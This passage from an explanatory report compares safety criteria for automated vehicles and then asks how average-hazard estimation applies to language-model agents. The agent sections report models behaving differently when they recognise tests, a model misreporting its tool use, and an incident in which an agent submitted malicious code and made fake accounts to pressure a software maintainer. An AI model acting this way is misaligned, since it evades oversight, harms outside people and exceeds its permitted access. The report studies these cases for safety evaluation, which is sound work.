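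An alternative criterion requires the system to avoid every crash that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A crash counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it. Testers represent this driver with a model that has a fixed reaction time and braking force. They run the model and the system through the same scenario, and the system fails if it crashes where the model does not. UN Regulation 157 supplies two models for three types of motorway event, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*.

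One car can be better by the criterion and another by the average, as in this invented comparison of crashes per 100 million miles.

| | Human drivers | Car C | Car D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful driver would have avoided | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| A careful driver could not have avoided | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 30 |

Car C has half as many crashes as car D but fails the criterion, while car D passes. Car D's extra crashes may be unavoidable once the test begins but preventable before then, so the criterion works better when the scenario starts early enough to include anything the car did to create the danger.

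Testing cannot show that a car avoids every preventable crash. If a car completes 300 randomly drawn preventable scenarios without a crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it crashes in fewer than about 1% of such scenarios. A regulator who adopts the criterion therefore has to either choose particular scenarios and treat them as representative, or tolerate a small rate of preventable crashes, which again means judging safety by an average, though over a narrower set of scenarios. ISO 34502, the 2022 standard for scenario-based evaluation, allows for such a rate.

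The careful driver is also hard to define. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises proposed UN guidance. Under that guidance, the competent and careful driver would be a general standard of comparison, and manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it. They could use a model driver, a description of good behaviour or a combination of approaches, and the guidance does not treat any of these as better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement with different imaginary drivers. As the earlier cut-in example showed, a half-second difference in reaction time can decide whether a crash counts as preventable.

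### Which criteria still need a distribution?

Only some of these alternatives remove the need to know how often scenarios occur.

| Criterion | Is a scenario distribution necessary? |
|---|---|
| Average hazard, for everyone or for one group | Yes |
| Conditional value at risk | Yes, and its tail must be accurate |
| Quantitative risk norm | Yes, or enough driving to count each type of incident directly |
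| Avoiding foreseeable and preventable crashes | Only to decide what is foreseeable |
| Worst case | No, but the analyst must set bounds on what can happen |
| A fixed rule, such as a full stop at stop signs | No, except to estimate how often the car breaks it |

The unsafe share of the parameter space also avoids frequencies, but it changes with the units in which the analyst measures the parameters.

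The criteria near the bottom of the table are easier to apply because they require less. A car could obey every written rule and still crash often in situations the rules do not cover. Koopman and Widen include limits on total risk among their possible constraints, which suggests that they too expect rules to supplement an estimate of risk.

### What the UN rules require

The UN forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, has produced two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. One is a global technical regulation, established on 24 June 2026. According to the session record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), 12 parties voted in favour, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote does not make the rules binding on drivers or manufacturers anywhere. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety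 regulator, explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and should give notice if it finds it cannot.

The other set is UN Regulation 185, under which national authorities would approve vehicles. According to the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of a notification dated 30 July 2026. The outcome will therefore be settled at the end of January 2027. Industry bodies at the June session described the technical provisions of the two texts as fully harmonised.

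Neither text appears to make approval depend on a single average. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, reports that the draft relies on a *safety case* rather than a single "bright-line" performance metric. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after release. UN News adds that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria, and that the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

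The most detailed requirements concern the choice of scenarios. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several paragraphs of Regulation 185. Manufacturers must describe how they identify and generate three kinds of scenario:

- nominal scenarios, which are normal driving;
- critical scenarios, which call for prompt action to avoid or soften a crash;
- failure scenarios, in which part of the system has broken down.

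They must choose scenarios that give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and state the metrics and targets they used to judge coverage. Assessors look at the combined coverage of all three kinds of testing and can reject a safety case if that coverage is inadequate.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, writes that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence", but the paragraphs it quotes include real-world testing as one of the three sources of evidence. Those paragraphs also do not require manufacturers to weight scenarios by how often they occur. Coverage alone gives no failure rate, so a manufacturer that meets the requirement will still need something like an average hazard if it claims a low crash rate in its safety case.

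Assessors will also run their own confirmatory tests. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they would consider the operational domain and the manufacturer's safety claims when choosing scenarios. This is a sensible way to look for weak points in a safety argument, but not to estimate an average hazard.

Frequency and severity become relevant again after approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal by SAE, an engineering body, that a performance problem in service should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. This is close to the reasoning behind an average, although it applies to one problem at a time.

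Crashes are too rare to give quick warning of such problems, so monitors also need earlier signs. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a paper on *safety performance indicators* that the European Commission submitted in October. These include lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, and leading ones, such as near misses. The paper describes tests of several indicators on recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Both results are good, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms could still be false.

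Several details of the rules remain unsettled. A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them. In May, experts considered adding animals to the definition of other road users. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. If an assessor calculates an average, such a definition could affect which harms the score includes.

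UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, takes a similar approach to the UN rules. Under it, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case defines what is acceptable. Koopman and Widen point out that this gives whoever writes the safety case latitude to decide what "safe" means. The UN rules give manufacturers similar freedom in setting coverage targets and defining the careful driver. In both cases, much depends on how hard the assessor questions those choices. UL 4600 counts damage to property and the environment as losses, along with injuries to people and animals, and it highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. It also requires manufacturers to use safety performance indicators and feedback from the road to find hazards they missed.

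American enforcement has mostly ignored averages. The US regulator looks for breaches of specific standards and for defects it can link to a pattern of losses. Koopman and Widen write that it has not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on safety. In one case, it investigated a driver-assistance system over collisions with emergency vehicles, counting at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall was based on what the crashes had in common, not on a fault that engineers could reproduce. A manufacturer in that position gains little by showing that its cars crash less than others overall.

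### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

Once a fleet is on the road, its operator can compare its crash rate directly with that of human drivers. The industry calls a favourable result a *positive risk balance*, and Koopman and Widen report that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise made it the main criterion in their public statements on safety. The comparison requires no simulator or estimated distribution of scenarios, because the cars meet scenarios in their natural proportions, but it is difficult to choose which human drivers to compare them with.

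Suppose a fleet has driven 50 million miles with eight reported injuries and no deaths. At the US rates that Kalra and Paddock give, human drivers would have caused about 38.5 reported injuries and 0.5 deaths over that distance. If the injuries are independent, the fleet's injury rate is between 59% and 91% below the human rate, with 95% confidence. The absence of deaths shows very little, because human drivers would have a 58% chance of covering the same distance without one, and the fleet's true death rate could still be more than five times theirs. A low injury rate therefore doesn't establish a low death rate, especially if the crashes that the fleet avoids are mostly minor.

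The national rate may also be the wrong benchmark. It includes motorways and country roads, while a robotaxi may drive only in one city. It also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, who are unlike the UN's competent and careful driver. If careful drivers caused a quarter as many injuries as the average, they would cause about 9.6 over the same distance. The fleet's rate could then be anywhere from 64% lower to 64% higher than theirs, so its record, though clearly better than the average driver's, would not show whether the fleet is as safe as a careful driver.

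Independent researchers depend on the companies for much of the evidence. Public crash databases come out on a fixed schedule, but Scanlon notes that for some technologies only the developers can supply the information needed to trace performance. Scanlon also thinks scientists need peer-reviewed or independent reports to reach a consensus.

Even a fair comparison per mile can be misleading about the effect on a city, because it assumes that robotaxis replace cars. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis may also attract passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. If a robotaxi caused half as many deaths per passenger mile as a human-driven car, and a bus caused a tenth as many, total deaths would rise once more than about 56% of the robotaxi's passenger miles came from buses.

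## Can the method be applied to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model does a task on a computer. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is finished. The formula for average hazard applies to an agent as it does to a car. The scenario x is a task together with all the conditions fixed at its start, h(x) is the probability that the agent does something harmful, and p(x) is how often users set that task. All three are harder to define or estimate than in driving, and a language model can also recognise a test and behave differently.

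### An operational domain for a general-purpose model

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the operational domain from cars to AI systems in general. Most AI audits at the time examined a system's general properties without stating where people would use it. Khlaaf argues that the number of possible applications makes the risk of general-purpose models "intractable" to evaluate, and would have assessors examine each intended use separately. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

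Khlaaf describes a domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race and age, and assets such as data and money. Assessors work through the combinations and list the hazards in each. One of Khlaaf's examples combines health, training data and race. The hazard is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because too few of its training images show darker skin.

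Defining a domain as a list of tasks suits a product with one purpose, but an open-ended agent's tasks have no fixed boundary because a user can type any request. A company has much more control over what the agent can reach, such as files, accounts and network addresses. If the company enforces limits on access, an agent without internet access cannot attack an outside website, whatever the user asks. A domain for an agent is therefore probably more useful as a list of permissions than of tasks, although a list of permissions gives little idea of what the agent will be doing.

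Khlaaf also objects to borrowing failure rates from hardware, because software failures are systematic, meaning that the same cause produces the same failure until someone changes the design. But an average hazard does not require random faults. If a car crashes whenever another car cuts in less than two metres ahead, the fault is completely systematic, and the crash rate depends on how often that happens. Khlaaf's other point, that developers design how a model learns and not what it learns, is harder to answer. Developers therefore cannot work out a model's failure probability from its design and have to measure it under conditions like those of real use.

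### Estimating rates from real conversations

A company that runs a chatbot already has a record of what people ask it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such records at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
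2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use another language model as a grader to count each known kind, which gives a forecast rate.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

Each scenario is a shortened conversation that the researchers draw from real use, so the forecast can be an unweighted average.

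The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. For the main test, on GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

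That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others. Anyone who knew the old rates could have achieved a high correlation by guessing that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, this guess was about as good as the simulation overall. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful in the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of them.

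The simulation also did better than one of OpenAI's existing tests, which consists of prompts that have already made models misbehave. These prompts come from a test distribution that favours failures, and nobody knows the weights that would correct for this. In the 13 comparable cases where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and the difficult prompts did so 7 times.

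The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Any difference between the rate in these rewritten replies and the real rate must come from the simulated environment, and is called simulator bias. The other source of error is that the forecast starts from conversations with the older model, whose replies had influenced what users wrote next. Without the simulator bias, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

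Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's records. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but often not to tell which of two similar models is safer. Estimates from WildChat identified the better model 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

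### From conversations to computer work

A chatbot's next reply depends mostly on the conversation so far, but an agent's next action also depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since the original conversation. Recreating their earlier state exactly is often impractical. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. The simulator could consult the original session and a database of earlier tool responses, run commands in a copy of the code from that date, and read network services without changing them. Another model then tried to pick the real continuation from a real and a simulated one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of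 the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had them all, where random guessing would give 50%.

Realistic sessions can still give unrealistic failure rates. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so an imitator that produced plausible responses but too few strange errors could make an agent look safer than it is. More reassuringly, replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is a harder test, because the new model may act differently from the one in the recording.

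The average hazard also depends on whether the unit is a tool call or a session, since an agent may make hundreds of calls in one session. If each call has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing harm, a session with 300 calls has about a one-in-333 chance.

Simulation can't reliably detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The same limit applies to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. The researchers searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies and found no new kind. They calculate that this rules out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 replies, if the search reliably finds anything that appears at least ten times. They suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and correcting the estimates to account for this, as in importance sampling. But old conversations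 may not include the situations in which a model with new abilities would fail.

Testers can invent such situations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The scenarios vary the kind of activity, the model's autonomy and whether it faces replacement, among other things. None of the tested models could reliably distinguish the resulting sessions from real use. However, an invented scenario cannot show how often a situation occurs in practice, even if it is realistic. If an agent misbehaved in 5% of sessions in which it faced replacement, the effect on its average hazard would depend on how often it faces replacement in real use.

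### Who decides whether the agent failed?

A crash is usually obvious, but someone has to judge whether an agent misled its user or had permission to delete a file. With hundreds of thousands of runs, testers usually leave this to another language model. If this grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless runs, the measured rate is

θ_measured = sθ + f(1 − θ)

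Suppose one run in 10,000 is a failure, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. A million runs then contain 100 failures. The grader flags 90 of them along with about 1,000 harmless runs, so the measured rate is almost 11 times the true rate.

A tester who knew s and f could solve the equation for θ. But to get within 10% of the true rate, the tester would have to know f to within about 1%, which would mean checking some 12 million harmless runs. Having people review the 1,090 flagged runs and keep the 90 real failures takes much less work. The estimate is then 10% too low, because the grader missed the other ten failures. In practice the tester would not know the size of this error, because finding missed failures means searching the unflagged runs, and only about one in 100,000 of those is a failure.

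OpenAI's comparison of forecast and observed rates does not test the graders, because the same graders produced both figures. If they missed half of all deception, the two rates could match exactly while both were half the true rate. Williams and colleagues add that detecting deception often depends on signs of intent in the model's written reasoning, and that future models' reasoning may not contain them.

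### Repeats and close variants

Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times on each of 18 models and used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each.

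| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if every try were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |

These five models average 86% in the third column. The last column, calculated from the single-try scores, shows what would happen if every try had the same chance of failing. The real results are much better, so the failures must be concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got wrong.

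The difficult questions were often close variants of easy ones. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model gave wrong answers to only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. This is strong evidence against assuming that a language model that passes one case will pass neighbouring ones, as the Michigan group assumes for cars.

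These percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed. None of the questions involved agent work. A language model again graded the answers. When a second model reviewed those marked wrong, it judged about 3% of them possibly correct, which is 0.3% of all answers. A grading error of that size hardly affects these results, but it would be 30 times as large as a failure rate of one in 10,000.

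Running each scenario once is still the most efficient way to estimate average hazard, as it is for cars, provided the scenarios are a random sample from real use. But one run without a failure is weak evidence that the agent is safe in that particular scenario, and even weaker evidence that it would be safe if the scenario were worded slightly differently.

A single run can miss dangerous behaviour, as a test that went wrong in July 2026 shows. AISI gave several models a security challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 of 43 such runs for the company's model Claude Mythos 5. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted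 malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Nine runs in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. At that rate, a single run has a 79% chance of showing nothing wrong. The 21% is the hazard score of one scenario. AISI points out that the public does not get these models under such conditions, so to calculate an average hazard, an assessor would also need to know how often agents do comparable work with similar access and without filters.

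### When the model can recognise the test

Every estimate of θ from tests assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. For a car, this depends mainly on how accurate the simulator is. A language model can also pick up cues from the task itself that it is being tested, such as an exam-style question. Williams and colleagues compared how often GPT-5.2 did this in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as intended, and in real conversations.

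| Sign of test awareness | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, identifies the session as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions being tested | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model's written reasoning discusses how people oversee it | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The top row shows that the cues are present, but it doesn't show that the model used them. However, OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that awareness of being tested had already influenced alignment test results.

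The bias can be large. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the sessions it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests, the measured rate is about 0.11%, while the real rate is about 0.96%, almost nine times as high. In the OpenAI study, the rates of all three signs in simulated conversations were much closer to those in real use, within a factor of 2.6.

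Awareness may also raise the measured rate if a model attacks a target because it thinks the target is fake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's challenge in simulation. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

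Discarding every run in which a model's reasoning mentions a simulation would therefore be a mistake. In the original incident, Mythos 5 reasoned in the same way about real people, so that rule could have removed genuine attacks from the count. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure anyway.

An improvement is also hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report, says that AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Improved training would lower the hazard in use, while awareness might lower only the measured rate. Repeating the same test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Testers would need scenarios that the models cannot tell from real use,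 or rates measured in real use after release.

### Probabilities with little data behind them

Some of the most feared harms from advanced AI have never happened, so they don't appear in usage records. Two proposals from 2025 would estimate such risks by breaking them into steps, as engineers do for nuclear reactors.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, combine scenario building, which sets out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, with risk estimation, which gives the steps a likelihood and a severity. They object that AI companies mostly measure what their models can do. A high score on a hacking test is an input to a risk model, but it does not show how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. They suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results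 with limits set in advance.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed procedure and a workbook for carrying it out. Assessors start from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They record their evidence and assumptions, then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The workbook combines the results into a report card.

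An obvious objection is that these probabilities are based on little data. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because historical data are scarce or do not exist. They also warn that an AI system, unlike a pump or a valve, can develop new failure modes. Khlaaf had already called the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem.

Uncertainty about a chain of events grows quickly with each step. Suppose a harm requires four steps, and experts put the probability of each, given the steps before it, between 1% and 10%. The probability of the whole chain is then between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. If the experts' errors are independent and every value within a band is equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, the middle 95% of the distribution for the whole chain still spans a factor of about 170. That span is wider if the errors have a common cause, such as underestimating the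 model's general abilities. Touzet and colleagues criticise existing estimates for tending to overlook such dependencies.

A range this wide can still settle a decision if all of it lies on one side of the limit. Splitting the risk into steps also shows which steps testers could measure. They can run an agent repeatedly to measure how often it attempts an attack in a given situation, and stage attacks to measure how often a monitor catches them. The damage a successful attack would do depends on the people and systems it reaches, and estimates of that damage may rest almost entirely on expert judgement.
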